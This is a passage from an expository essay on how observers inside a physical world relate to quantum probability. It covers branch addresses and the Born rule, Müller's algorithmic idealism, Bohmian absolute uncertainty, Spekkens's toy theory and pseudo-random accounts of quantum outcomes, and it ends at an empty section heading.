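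The quantum state also contains every record of the photons, but it is still useful for prediction because its branches have a great deal in common. In nearly all the weight of the quantum state, the physicist's notebook matches the computer's log, the mirror stays where she left it, and photons never arrive where their amplitudes cancel. The theory predicts all of this without using her address, which she needs only for the results that quantum mechanics leaves open.

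### How many bits it takes to find a branch

Hutter says that locating an observer has nothing to do with quantum measurement, so using his method to locate a branch goes beyond his paper. This extension divides the interval from 0 to 1 in the ratio 9 to 1 for the first photon, then divides each piece in the same ratio for the second photon, and so on. Each branch ends up with a piece whose length p equals the branch's squared amplitude. An address of about −log₂ p binary digits is enough to identify that piece.

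A photon that goes through the mirror adds 0.152 bits to the address, and one that bounces off adds 3.322 bits. In a typical branch, by the Born rule's standard, about 900 of 1,000 photons go through. The address then takes

900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.322 ≈ 469 bits.

If all branches counted equally, we would divide every piece in half, and every address would take 1,000 bits. The table also includes two rules that weight each branch by the size of its amplitude, or by the fourth power of that size, instead of by the square. Both rules rescale the two weights so that they add up to one.

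| Rule for weighting results | Weights for "through" and "bounced" | Bits for a record with 100 bounces | Bits for a record with 500 bounces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Size of amplitude | 0.75 and 0.25 | 574 | 1,208 |
| Squared size (Born rule) | 0.9 and 0.1 | 469 | 1,737 |
| Fourth power | 0.988 and 0.012 | 652 | 3,188 |

A physicist can learn from a record with 100 bounces. The Born rule saves her 531 bits compared with equal weights, far more than the rule's few extra instructions take up. She could do nearly as well without any quantum theory by writing the number 0.9 into her observer program, which would take about 5 bits at the precision she needs. The Born rule does better when she uses many different mirrors. With 200 different coatings and 1,000 photons for each, separate numbers would take about 1,000 bits, but she can use the Born rule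 to calculate all the weights from amplitudes already in the world program.

This explains how someone could discover the Born rule in a deterministic universe, but not why the rule holds. The record with 500 bounces also exists, and the physicist who reads it follows the same method without error, yet she saves 737 bits by choosing equal weights.

She is very unusual if we weight branches by squared amplitude, because the branches with 500 or more bounces have a total weight of less than 10⁻²²¹. But if we count branches equally, more than half of them have at least 500 bounces, and fewer than one in 10¹⁵⁹ have 100 or fewer. The claim that most observers discover the Born rule therefore relies on the Born rule to define "most". Some defenders of branching try to derive the weights from other assumptions, such as principles of rational choice. If they succeed, the explanation will come from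 those assumptions and not from the length of an address.

The calculation also doesn't favour branching over collapse. For a theory with real chance, Hutter replaces the total with

Length(Q) + Length(S) + |log₂ P(o)|,

where Q and S are programs that calculate probabilities, and P(o) is the probability they give to the observed data. The last term for the record with 100 bounces is again 469 bits. A believer in collapse calls these bits noise and a believer in branching calls them an address, but the cost is the same. Any difference in total length has to come from the laws. The collapse theory needs a rule for when collapse happens, and the branching theory needs a rule for finding records in the quantum state and weighting them.

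### One stream of data and many worlds

Solomonoff induction predicts a single stream of data, and some critics conclude that it must count against many worlds. A program that simulates every branch must still print only one physicist's record, so it needs extra instructions to select her branch. The critics argue that a program simulating only her branch could leave those instructions out.

But no short program generates her record, so a single-world program must also read about 469 bits of random input for every 1,000 photons. The many-worlds program can read the same bits. The only difference is whether we describe the bits as determining what happens or as determining whose record to print.

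The single-world program also can't ignore the other branches from the start. When two paths of light rejoin, their amplitudes may cancel, so the program has to track both paths until they can no longer rejoin. If it then deletes one, it needs a rule for when to do so. A program that keeps every branch doesn't need that rule. To find the probability that the next digit is 1, it adds up the squared amplitudes of the branches that match the record so far and continue with a 1, then divides by the total for all branches that match the record. It then uses its random input to output a 1 with that probability. Deleting branches would save time and memory, but the Solomonoff prior depends only on program length, and the program that keeps every branch could well be shorter.

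This answers the critics but doesn't show that Solomonoff induction supports many worlds. If both programs print the same data with the same probabilities, no observation can change their relative weights. The prior assigns probabilities only to data, not to claims about what exists. Whether the unprinted branches are real depends on what we take a program's intermediate steps to represent. Someone who thinks the best program's internal workings describe reality could use its brevity to argue for many worlds, but this argument wouldn't persuade someone who regards programs as tools for prediction. Hutter says only that one might treat a substantial world program in the best pair as evidence of an objective reality.

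### Müller's theory without a world

Unlike Hutter's model, which places the observer in a world, Müller's simplest model contains only observer states and the probabilities of moving from one to the next. An observer state is a finite binary string that encodes everything the observer remembers and currently observes. The state x changes to either x0 or x1, with probabilities given by the Solomonoff prior, rescaled to add up to one.

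These are supposed to be real chances, not anyone's beliefs. Müller's example is an insect crawling along the edge of a table. The insect has a high chance of falling next, even if it is too simple to believe anything. Likewise, the Solomonoff prior is supposed to govern what happens to an observer who has never heard of it.

Müller later named the approach algorithmic idealism, and in *Algorithmic idealism* (2025) he reduces it to two postulates. The first is that an agent's momentary "self state", his new term for an observer state, determines everything there is to say about the agent at that moment, including what we can infer about its past and future. The second is that each possible next self state has the probability that a universal method of induction would assign it, given the current one.

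Different universal computers give different probabilities for the next bit, and Müller doesn't think any of them is correct. His theory predicts only what holds for every choice of computer. He compares this to the earlier shift in physics from Newton's laws, which determine what will happen, to quantum mechanics, which determines only the probabilities. Algorithmic idealism doesn't determine even a unique set of probabilities, only a family of distributions that differ from one another by at most a constant factor. Since the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, the most basic probabilities in Müller's theory are uncomputable too.

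Even so, observers should seem to live in a world with computable laws. The Solomonoff prior is equivalent to a mixture of probabilistic theories that gives more weight to short ones, so most observers who collect enough data will find that a fairly simple probabilistic law fits it. A full proof needs more care, because the mixture also includes theories whose probabilities a program can only approach from below. Müller doesn't claim to predict which law observers will find. The Born rule could be the law in one observer's world, but the theory doesn't single it out.

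Algorithmic idealism also rejects the idea of indexical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which of several identical copies you are. Cosmologists sometimes worry about "Boltzmann brains", brains that form by chance out of random particles, complete with false memories. Müller imagines Bob, who lives on a planet in a universe that also contains 10⁹⁰ random copies of his current state. If Bob's chances depended on counting copies, he should expect to have a bizarre experience at any moment. In Müller's theory, Bob is the state that all the copies share, and what he sees next depends on how simply a program can continue that state.

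A program that follows Bob on his planet can be fairly short, because the laws of physics and his past explain most of his memories. A program that selects random brains can also be short, but it would almost never produce Bob's particular memories. It could instead search for a brain with exactly those memories, but then it would have to contain a description of them all. Either way, the strange future gets very little weight. By the same reasoning, the number of branches does not directly affect what a physicist will see at the mirror.

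In *Algorithmic Idealism*, Müller (2026) says that he would accept the many-worlds interpretation if he were a realist, and that he doesn't expect any experiment to contradict it. He sees an overlap between his task of finding the chances of moving between self states and the many-worlds theorist's task of deriving the Born rule.

### Bell correlations from forgetting

Müller also tries to recover a distinctively quantum effect. Bell's theorem limits how strongly two distant measurements can be correlated if each result depends only on the local setting and on causes that the two sides share. Suppose Alice chooses setting 0 or 1, a distant device also has setting 0 or 1, and each side gets +1 or −1. The correlation for each pair of settings is the average product of the two results over many runs. With only shared local causes, the sum of the correlations for (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), minus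 the correlation for (1,1), can't exceed 2, but quantum mechanics allows about 2.83.

Müller adds the assumption that an observer state can lose its last bit. If Alice's state returns to exactly what it was before a run, she can never notice, because her future depends only on her current state. He then describes a source that sends both sides one of four equally likely instructions:

| Instruction | Alice, setting 0 | Alice, setting 1 | Distant device, setting 0 | Distant device, setting 1 |
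|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | erased | +1 | +1 |
| B | erased | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| C | erased | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| D | −1 | erased | −1 | −1 |

If Alice chooses setting 0, she remembers only runs with instruction A or D, and her result equals the distant result whatever the device's setting. If she chooses setting 1, she remembers only runs with B or C, where the results are equal for the device's setting 0 and opposite for its setting 1. The four averages are 1, 1, 1 and −1, so the total is 4. An outsider who counted each erased run as zero would find averages half as large and a total of 2, which is within Bell's limit.

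Alice can't use this to receive a message. Whatever setting she chooses, half of the distant results she remembers are +1 and half are −1, and the device's setting doesn't affect how often she gets each of her own results. According to Müller, correlations that arise in this way can exceed Bell's limit but must obey no-signalling.

The example doesn't come close to deriving quantum mechanics. Its total of 4 is larger than quantum mechanics permits, so it doesn't explain why the totals measured in experiments don't exceed about 2.83. Physicists already know that throwing away selected runs can produce false Bell violations, and here the selection happens in the observer's memory. The mechanism also depends on forgetting, which is impossible in the simplest model because each state contains all the earlier ones.

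Müller has become more careful about this result. He wrote in the abstract of his 2019 preprint that the theory predicts Bell violations, but in the published abstract he wrote only that they "might be understood as consequences" of it. In *Algorithmic Idealism*, he calls the theorem valid but preliminary, because it rests on too many assumptions, and says he is still working on a model that includes forgetting.

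### Choosing the observer before the universe

Levin (2025), in *Assumptions of randomness in cosmology models*, keeps the external world but constructs it in a different order. Cosmologists often assume that our place in the universe is typical, as if it were chosen at random. In an infinite universe, no such choice can be uniform. If infinitely many equal regions each had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite, and if each had probability zero, the total would be zero.

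Levin proposes that we designate the observer first and then use randomness to build the universe around her, so that nobody has to choose her location from an infinite space. One difficulty, he admits, is that such a model has to extend into her past as well as her future.

The proposal bears on branching because Levin concludes that, in some models, "the choice of the observer is actually the source of the randomness". In these models, the universe as a whole is in a pure state, which means that its quantum description leaves nothing uncertain. But each observer can see only a part of it, and in quantum mechanics, unlike in classical physics, a part can have more entropy, or uncertainty, than the whole. For example, two photons can be in a perfectly known joint state, with zero bits of entropy, while each photon measured alone behaves like a fair coin, with one bit of entropy.

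Even a theory of a deterministic universe must therefore specify which facts it treats as random and what their probabilities are. Levin points out that a follower of Laplace could have God choose the positions and speeds of all particles at the start of time, or at the end, or choose only the positions at both ends and let the equations determine the rest. The laws of motion are the same in all three cases, but the predictions differ.

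Levin also says that an observer must be able to copy and preserve data reliably, which a bacterium can do by passing information to its descendants. Starting with an observer also excludes lifeless universes before anyone calculates probabilities, which makes the tiny chance of life arising spontaneously less puzzling.

The proposal solves the problem of infinite space by changing the question, but it helps less with the photon record. After 1,000 photons the number of branches is finite, so we could choose among them uniformly. But a uniform choice gives the wrong probabilities. Designating an observer first doesn't give us a reason to weight her possible records by squared amplitude, so we still have to assume the Born rule separately.

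### Agents that look for themselves in physics

Infra-Bayesian physicalism extends Kosoy and Appel's decision theory, which uses sets of probability distributions. It is meant to work without a separate program like Hutter's s, which Kosoy and Appel call a bridge rule. They suspect that describing how fundamental physics translates into an agent's sensory data takes more bits than describing the laws of physics.

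One reply is that an ideal predictor incurs this penalty only once, however long it runs. Kosoy and Appel answer that the penalty can be far larger for practical learners. For example, an agent that has to guess an n-digit binary password, and learns only whether each guess is right, may need about 2ⁿ attempts.

They also object that bridge rules give the observer too much importance. Suppose someone throws a towel over an agent's camera. From the agent's point of view, "every pixel is black" is a very simple event, so a hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever it happens needs few extra bits. The hypothesis is physically absurd, because a towel on one camera has no special role in the universe.

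In this theory, a hypothesis covers both the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. The agent asks which programs the universe is running, and locates itself by asking which inputs the universe runs the agent's source code on. To test whether the universe is running a program, the agent imagines that the program had a different output and checks whether anything physical would have to be different. For example, if a calculator displays a digit of pi, changing the digit would change the display, so the universe is running that calculation. If changing the digit would have no physical effect, the agent has no reason to think the universe is running the calculation.

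The test works only if the agent starts with no fixed probabilities for the program's outputs. An agent that is already certain that 2 + 2 = 4 can't consider a world in which the answer is 5, so by this test it would conclude that every universe runs that calculation. With ordinary probabilities, nearly every program would count as running all the time, so Kosoy and Appel represent hypotheses as sets of distributions.

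In the photon experiment, the physicist can be modeled as a program that receives a result and decides what to write in her notebook. If the result is a real chance event, the physical world contains her response to "through" with probability 0.9 and her response to "bounced" with probability 0.1. By the theory's test, the universe then runs her program on each input with those probabilities. If the physical state contains every branch, it contains both responses, so by the same test the universe certainly runs her program on both inputs, whatever the amplitudes are. An agent that cared only about which programs are running would then treat the 90/10 mirror and the fair one alike.

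To avoid this, a quantum hypothesis has to include the Born rule. One option is to keep a quantum state that never collapses and use it to assign probabilities to the results of each possible measurement, leaving the correlations between different measurements unspecified. A set of probability distributions can represent this by including every joint distribution consistent with the Born probabilities. The agent then plans for the worst case in the set.

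The test can show that the universe runs certain programs, but not that it runs no others. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that the agent never consider an outcome worse because the universe runs more programs. For such an agent, the worst case is that the universe runs as few programs as the Born probabilities allow. At the mirror, this means planning as if only one version of the physicist will see a result, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two possible results, even though every branch remains in the quantum state. The agent's plans then resemble those of someone who believes in collapse, but only because we put the Born rule into the hypothesis.

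The requirement has implausible consequences for ethics. It implies that the destruction of the universe is the worst possible outcome, and that creating a separate world can never be bad overall, however much suffering it contains. A selfish agent that met the requirement would regard death as the worst thing that could happen to it and would never object to having more copies of itself. Many people think some lives are worse than no life at all, and they would say the same about a branch that contained only misery. Kosoy has called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and says every solution she knows of requires accepting some strange philosophical conclusion.

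## Limits on knowledge that bind only observers inside the world

Under the branching reading, every record is real and each physicist is unsure which one is hers. Another proposal keeps a single world with a single record. That world has a definite state at every moment and follows deterministic laws, but observers are made of the same matter as the things they measure. To measure something, they have to interact with it, which may disturb it, and they have to record the result in a notebook or brain that is part of the same world. Someone outside who saw the whole state could calculate the future, but an observer inside might be unable to, however good her instruments.

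### A machine with two questions

In 1956, Edward Moore described a simple case, a machine with four internal states, two buttons and a lamp. He designed it as a deterministic model of complementarity, the quantum rule that no experiment can measure both properties in certain pairs, such as position and momentum, with unlimited precision.

| State | Lamp | Next state after button 0 | Next state after button 1 |
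|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | on | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the lamp is off, so the machine is in state 1, 2 or 3. Pressing button 0 shows whether it was in state 2, because the lamp stays off if it was and comes on if it wasn't. Pressing button 1 shows whether it was in state 3, because the lamp comes on only in that case. If the machine began in state 1, the two results together would identify the state by ruling out 2 and 3, but the experimenter can get only one of them. Button 0 moves the machine to state 4, where it would also be if it had begun in state 3, so no later press can distinguish state 1 from state 3 as the starting state. Button 1 moves it to state 3, where it would also be if it had begun in state 2, so no later press can distinguish state 1 from state 2.

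*Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares the two buttons to measurements of an electron's position and velocity, where answering either question changes the electron too much to answer the other. Someone who opened Moore's machine and saw its state could answer both questions, as could an experimenter who had two identical copies and pressed a different button on each. Svozil (2003), in *Computational universes*, notes that physicists can't do this with a single photon, because they can't copy its unknown state. He adds that complementarity can arise in any world that a universal computer generates, since the computer can simulate machines like Moore's.

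Svozil's own example is a machine with three states and three buttons. Each button shows whether the machine was in the state with the same number, and then puts it in that state. The possible questions about the machine have the same logical structure as questions about an electron's spin along three directions. But if a button gives the answer no, pressing it again gives yes, whereas repeating a quantum measurement confirms the first result. According to Svozil, finite machines also can't reproduce contextuality or the continuous range of directions along which physicists can measure spin.

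These machines are also a poor model of the mirror, because Moore's experimenter lacks information about the past, whereas a physicist at the mirror lacks information about the future. After a single press, the experimenter can use the lamp and the table to work out the machine's current state and predict every flash from then on. If she keeps pressing button 0 from state 1, for example, the lamp goes on, off, off, and repeats this forever. *A Non-Probabilistic Model of Relativised Predictability in Physics* (2015) uses a similar machine to show that complementarity is compatible with computable output.

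Suppose a predictor knows the table of a deterministic machine with N states but not its starting state. If she gives each starting state a probability of 1/N, she assigns the actual outputs a probability of at least 1/N, so her total log loss is at most log₂ N bits. For Moore's machine, the limit is 2 bits. The fair mirror produces one bit per photon indefinitely, so a deterministic world that imitated it forever would need unlimited hidden information.

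### Bohm's particles

Bohm's theory has such a store in the exact positions of its particles. Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghí (1992), in *Quantum Equilibrium and the Origin of Absolute Uncertainty*, give the theory in two equations. One is Schrödinger's equation, the deterministic law for the wave function ψ, which assigns an amplitude to every possible arrangement of the particles. The other gives each particle's velocity. For one particle on a line, it is

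v = (ħ/m) × Im(ψ′/ψ),

where m is the particle's mass, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, ψ′ is the slope of ψ at the particle's position, and Im means the imaginary part. If ψ is the wave e^(ikx), then ψ′/ψ is ik everywhere, and the particle moves at the constant speed ħk/m. If ψ has no imaginary part, the particle stands still. With several particles, each one's velocity can depend on where all the others are, even distant ones.

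Suppose an atom's wave approaches a barrier that lets nine-tenths of it through. (This form of the theory covers slow particles with mass, so the example uses an atom rather than a photon.) If the atom moves along a line, its possible paths in that wave never cross, because the wave and the atom's position together fix its velocity, and two paths that met would be the same path. The possible paths therefore stay in order, so the atom goes through if it starts in the front nine-tenths of the wave, measured by |ψ|², and bounces off if it starts farther back.

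The velocity law ensures that if the positions of many atoms with the same wave follow |ψ|² at one time, they follow it at all later times. Dürr and colleagues call this property equivariance, and they call the |ψ|² distribution of positions quantum equilibrium. In quantum equilibrium, 90 percent of the atoms start in front, so 90 percent go through, as the Born rule predicts.

To see why a physicist can't find out which atoms are in front, let X be the atom's position and Y the positions of all the other particles in the universe, including those in her brain and instruments. Strictly speaking, only the universe as a whole has a wave function, Ψ(x, y). We get the atom's own wave, ψ(x), by putting the actual value of Y into Ψ and rescaling. If |Ψ|² gives the joint probabilities, then the probability of the atom's position, given everything else, is

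P(x | Y) = |Ψ(x, Y)|² / ∫ |Ψ(x′, Y)|² dx′ = |ψ(x)|².

Anything the physicist knows about the atom must be recorded somewhere in Y, and all of Y gives her no more information about the atom than |ψ|² does. If her assistant used any meter reading or hunch to choose 100 of 1,000 atoms with the same wave, about 90 of those 100 would still go through.

She can measure the position more precisely, but the measurement changes Y and therefore ψ. The new wave is narrower, and narrow waves spread quickly, so she can predict later positions less precisely. Dürr and colleagues call this limit "absolute uncertainty". It doesn't apply to the past. Once she has seen an atom go through, she knows that it started in front. Moore's experimenter, by contrast, could learn enough to predict the machine's later behavior but could not always work out the state it started in.

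Dürr and colleagues allow an exception to the limit for observers who are part of the system. Suppose a physicist in a sealed laboratory sees an atom go through. A colleague outside may describe the laboratory, including the physicist, with a wave function that contains both possible results, that the atom went through and that it did not. The physicist inside then knows more about the laboratory than that wave function specifies. The limit always depends on where we draw the line between a system and its environment.

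Unlike Moore's machine, Bohm's theory gives the same predictions as quantum mechanics for every experiment on slow particles, including those that show contextuality. Dürr and colleagues say their analysis is fundamentally nonrelativistic and leave open how to extend it to relativity.

### Why the particles should start in equilibrium

The derivation assumed that |Ψ|² gives the right probabilities for the whole universe. Since we have only one universe, Dürr and colleagues use |Ψ|² to define which starting arrangements are typical, not as a frequency among universes. They prove that in the overwhelming majority of starting arrangements, as measured by |Ψ|², long series of experiments obey the Born rule.

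Valentini (2019) objects in *Foundations of statistical mechanics and the status of the Born rule* that this argument is circular. Suppose a large number of particles each have a wave that is flat within each of two equal boxes, and |ψ|² gives the boxes weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Nearly all arrangements have about 90 percent of the particles in the first box if we measure sets of arrangements by |Ψ|², but about 98.8 percent if we measure them by |Ψ|⁴. As the number of particles goes to infinity, each measure gives probability zero to the arrangements that are typical by the other.

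Defenders reply that |Ψ|² is special because it is equivariant, meaning that particles distributed as |Ψ|² at one time remain so as Ψ changes, which is generally not true of |Ψ|⁴. Valentini answers that a convenient property of the particles' later motion can't determine where they started. The defenders can explain why the Born rule persists once it holds, but not why it held in the first place. A physicist inside the world must keep her knowledge in Y, but Y is uninformative only if we also assume equilibrium.

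Valentini prefers to treat the starting positions as a question for experiment. The particles may have begun out of equilibrium and reached it during the big bang, much as a gas settles to an even temperature. Traces of the earlier state might survive in the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, or in exotic particles that stopped interacting very early.

Out of equilibrium, people could also send instant messages. In *Signal-Locality in Hidden-Variables Theories*, Valentini proves this for every deterministic hidden-variable theory that agrees with quantum mechanics in equilibrium. Alice and Bob share many entangled pairs, and each measurement gives +1 or −1. By Bell's theorem, which also assumes measurement independence, the result on at least one side, say Alice's, must sometimes depend on the distant setting. When Bob changes his setting, some pairs that would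 have given Alice +1 now give −1, and others change from −1 to +1. In equilibrium the two groups are equally large, because half of Alice's results are +1 whatever Bob does. In Bohm's theory, if both sides use identical equipment and start with parallel settings, turning Bob's setting by 90 degrees changes a quarter of Alice's results, an eighth in each direction.

Out of equilibrium, the two groups will generally differ in size. If 15 percent of the results change from +1 to −1 and 10 percent change from −1 to +1, Alice's share of +1s falls by five percentage points. Over 1,600 pairs, that drop is about four times the usual random variation, which is enough for Bob to send her one bit. Anyone who knew the hidden variables better than the Born rule allows could create such an imbalance by sorting the pairs beforehand. *Signal-Locality and Subquantum Information in Deterministic Hidden-Variables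 Theories* adds that in any such theory the uncertainty principle holds if and only if the hidden variables are in equilibrium.

Valentini compares our situation to the heat death of the universe, in which there is plenty of energy but no machine can use it to do work. If he is right, absolute uncertainty depends on the present condition of matter, and a physicist inside the world who found matter out of equilibrium could learn more than the limit allows.

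### Observers who try to measure themselves

In 1995, Thomas Breuer proved a theorem that doesn't depend on equilibrium. In the version in *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (2012), an observer can't distinguish two states of a system that contains her if her own part is in the same state in both. Suppose she has 3 bits of memory and the rest of her world has 2 bits. The world then has 32 possible states but her memory has only 8, so each memory state is compatible with four states of the world, which she can't tell apart.

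The theorem covers both classical and quantum worlds. Suppose the observer measures a photon at the fair mirror. On the branching reading, she and the photon end up in a joint superposition of the two results, while on the collapse reading they end up in one result or the other, with probability one half each. Both readings give the observer, taken alone, exactly the same state. An outside observer could in principle distinguish them by measuring the photon and the first observer together, but the first observer can't perform that measurement herself. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* accepts this but disputes Breuer's further claim that she couldn't distinguish the two cases even over many repetitions.

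Breuer's theorem concerns all the states that the world could be in, and it doesn't explain uncertainty about a single photon or atom. It allows the classical observer to copy both outside bits into her memory, after which only 8 of the 32 states remain possible and her memory distinguishes them all. The theorem doesn't prevent her from knowing an atom's exact position and velocity, and it gives no probabilities for what she doesn't know.

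David Wolpert published a different kind of limit in 2008, which applies even to observers with unlimited memory and computing power. His "inference device" is anything that we can set up with a question about the world and that then answers yes or no. A device can infer a quantity if, for each possible value, some set-up guarantees that it correctly answers whether the quantity has that value. No device can infer its own answer, because both yes and no would be wrong answers to the question "Will your answer be no?"

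Two devices also cannot each infer the other's answer if we can set them up independently. Suppose we ask device A whether device B will answer yes, and ask B whether A will answer no. If A is correct, the two answers are the same, and if B is correct, they differ, as in the game of matching pennies. A and B therefore cannot both be perfect predictors in any world, deterministic or not. But a device could still predict what every photon does at a mirror and fail only on questions tied to its own answers, so Wolpert's limits do not explain the Born rule, interference or complementarity.

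### Spekkens's toy theory

Robert Spekkens came much closer to quantum mechanics in 2007 by making a limit on knowledge his starting assumption. The simplest system in his toy theory is always in one of four states, so the answers to two yes-or-no questions would identify the state. An observer can know at most one of those answers. She may know that the state is 1 or 2, for example, but not which.

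Suppose she knows that the state is 1 or 3, and she measures whether it is in the pair {1, 2} or the pair {3, 4}. The two results are equally likely. If she gets {1, 2}, the state must have been 1. If it stayed there, she would know both answers, which the rule forbids. The measurement therefore has to disturb the system, leaving it in state 1 or moving it to state 2 with equal probability. Afterwards she knows only that the state is 1 or 2. Repeating the measurement gives the same result, as in quantum mechanics. As in Bohm's theory, she knows more about the past than about the present.

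The toy theory has counterparts of complementarity, interference and entanglement, and it forbids copying unknown states. But each system has its own definite state, which nothing distant can affect, so the theory can't reproduce violations of Bell's inequalities. It can't reproduce contextuality either. Its probabilities are also too limited. An observer of a simple system can have only six states of maximal knowledge, one for each pair of the four underlying states, whereas a two-state quantum system has a continuous range. Two different pairs share one state or none, so a maximally informed observer gives every result a probability of 0, ½ or 1, which rules out a mirror with 90/10 odds.

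Spekkens applies his rule to observers outside the toy world. In 2022 Ladina Hausmann, Nuriya Nurgalieva and Lídia del Rio modelled the observers as toy systems too, with memories that obey the same rule. These agents are so limited that they can't choose which of two overlapping states to prepare, such as {1, 2} or {1, 3}. A device that prepared one or the other depending on an agent's memory would turn some permitted joint states of the memory and the system into forbidden ones. An experimenter who freely chooses what to prepare, as Spekkens imagines, therefore couldn't be part of the toy world.

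Toy agents can reason about one another's measurements without contradiction, even in experiments with sealed laboratories, where agents who apply quantum theory to each other can reach conflicting conclusions.

### Whether a theory of agents may use the outside view

Svozil (2014), in *Locating possible sources of physical indeterminism*, illustrates the outside view with a computer game. The player's decisions come from outside the game world, so the characters could find no cause for them within it. He argues that the characters could never rule out a hidden cause or prove that their world is deterministic.

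Svozil also imagines an agent with two unlabelled boxes, one containing a chaotic classical system and the other a quantum mirror. He calls it an open question whether the agent could tell them apart by their output alone. It couldn't in at least one ideal case, where the classical box starts with a uniformly random number and outputs its binary digits one at a time, as the doubling rule does. That box produces any given record with the same probability as a fair mirror.

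A theory can still use an outside view that nobody can occupy, if that view explains something. In Bohm's theory, the outside view explains why each measurement has a single result, without a special law for measurements. But it gives the agent no extra evidence. A program that reads the particles' starting positions from random input gives the same probabilities for the agent's observations as a program that models collapse.

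A Solomonoff predictor would eventually predict the results better than the Born rule allows if the starting positions instead had a short description, the laws were computable and nothing else was random. This doesn't contradict Dürr and colleagues' theorem, which covers only typical starting positions, because computable ones aren't typical.

AIXI stands outside its environment, like the player of the game, but it can still face limits on what it can learn. Moore's experimenter also stood outside the machine, but she had only the buttons and the lamp, just as AIXI has only actions and percepts. If Moore's machine begins in state 1, AIXI can't find that out either. Moore also proved, as *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) recounts, that no finite set of experiments can identify an unknown machine, because another machine might behave the same way for a million presses and then differ.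 AIXI gives such a machine a lower weight if its description is longer, but never rules it out.

The limit in Bohm's theory has a different source. The physicist's records, unlike AIXI's memory, are part of Y. This matters if someone undoes a measurement. Suppose an atom can take either of two paths, which rejoin so that the amplitudes cancel at one of two exits. A marker moves to show which path the atom took, and a reversed interaction then moves it back. If a physicist reads the marker before it moves back, the amplitudes no longer cancel, because her brain still contains a trace of the path. Svozil makes a similar point about reversible machines, where an experimenter can restore the original state only by losing everything she has learned.

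If AIXI could read the marker without leaving a trace in its environment, it would know the atom's path and still find that the atom never left by the forbidden exit. No physicist inside the world could do both. The environment program determines whether AIXI can. If the program makes every reading leave a lasting physical record, as a real camera does, the cancellation disappears and AIXI faces the same limit as the physicist. AIXI's definition doesn't require such a record, so anyone who uses AIXI to model a real observer has to include it in the environment.

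Breuer's theorem doesn't limit AIXI, because AIXI is not part of the system it observes. Wolpert's argument still applies in a weaker form. Suppose the environment contains a lamp that lights exactly when AIXI answers "no", and AIXI is asked whether the lamp will light. Either answer is wrong, however much computing power AIXI has. But AIXI predicts percepts separately for each possible action, so it can still correctly predict that the lamp will stay dark if it answers "yes" and light if it answers "no".

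## Proposals that quantum outcomes are pseudo-random

Bohm's theory makes the world deterministic by giving it an unlimited store of hidden digits. Several physicists and computer scientists have proposed that a much smaller store might be enough. A short program might contain the laws of nature and the starting state of the universe, and also produce every photon detector click. If so, quantum outcomes are literally computable, and the Born rule describes how the program's output looks to people who can't work out the program.

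### Generators and seeds

A pseudo-random generator is a program that turns a short string of random bits, called the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. Cryptographers define "looks random" by what an observer with limited time can detect. A test is any program that reads a string and outputs yes or no. For each test, we compare the probability of a yes on a string from the generator, with a randomly chosen seed, to the probability of a yes on a string of coin flips. The generator is pseudo-random against observers with T steps of computing time if, for every test that finishes within T steps, the two probabilities differ by at most some tiny amount, such as one in a billion.

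The definition needs the time limit because a test with unlimited time could distinguish a generator's output from coin flips. A generator that stretches 256 bits into a million has at most 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, so the test could try every seed and check whether one reproduces the string. It would always find a match for the generator's output and almost never for coin flips. The computer scientist Andrew Yao showed that a generator passes every fast test exactly when no fast program can guess its next bit noticeably more than half the time. Nobody has proved that any generator meets this standard, because a proof would also solve the P versus NP problem, an open question about the limits of fast computation. Cryptographers rely on designs that have resisted attack for decades.

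The digits of pi don't meet the standard, although they pass the usual statistical tests. Pi has no secret seed, so a fast test can compare the data with pi.

These proposals differ from other deterministic theories in the length of the seed. Outcomes are computable only if a finite seed generates all of them. The doubling rule, for example, uses up one digit of its starting value at every step, so its seed is in effect as long as its output. In an intermediate case, suppose the world drew a fresh 256-bit seed for every million photons at the fair mirror. No finite program would print the whole record, but once a Solomonoff predictor had learned the generator, it would lose only about 256 bits on each million photons.

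### Schmidhuber's computable universes

Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, imagined a "Great Programmer" who runs every computable universe on one computer. The noise that a universe's inhabitants see may have no short description, or it may only seem patternless to them. For example, a very short algorithm might determine the positions of electrons light years apart. The inhabitants could easily miss this algorithm, since no algorithm can find the shortest program for arbitrary data.

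A few years later, Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, described how such a universe could work. One algorithm computes each state of the universe from the previous state and some noise. The noise decides how the wave function collapses, and a pseudo-random generator supplies the noise. Both parts are finite, so the whole history has a finite description. Schmidhuber argued that nothing in quantum physics excludes this, which is correct for single photons. (Pairs of distant particles are harder, because of Bell's theorem.)

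The main argument for the proposal is that chance doesn't explain where the enormous amount of information in a particular random history comes from. Schmidhuber made this argument in a 2001 mailing-list post, *Computing Randomness*, and called theories that give only probabilities incomplete for this reason. One remedy is to compute every possible history, which takes a much shorter program than computing a typical single one. This doesn't establish which history an observer should expect, so Schmidhuber appealed to computing time. His program for running all histories, FAST, can extend a patterned history quickly but takes at least twice as long for each further bit of a truly random one. He concluded that an observer should expect to be in a history with a short, fast program.

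This led Schmidhuber to predict that the decay times of free neutrons, which physicists treat as random, are fixed by a simple generator, so that widely separated neutrons follow a common pattern. He expected similar regularities in measurements on entangled particles and recommended re-examining the data. He suggested that such patterns might have gone unnoticed because nobody had looked for them systematically.

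He also listed reasons why a search might fail. The second billion binary digits of pi look random to anyone who doesn't recognise them. Missing data make the problem worse. The sequence 1, 2, 3 up to 100 has an obvious pattern, but someone who sees only 7, 19, 54 and 57 may not notice it. Physicists record a minute fraction of all quantum events, so they might see only scattered pieces of the generator's output. Since nobody can say in advance how long a search should take, an unsuccessful one doesn't refute the prediction. Physicists could confirm it only if the universe used a fairly poor generator, because a good one would pass every test they had time to run.

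### Cellular automata

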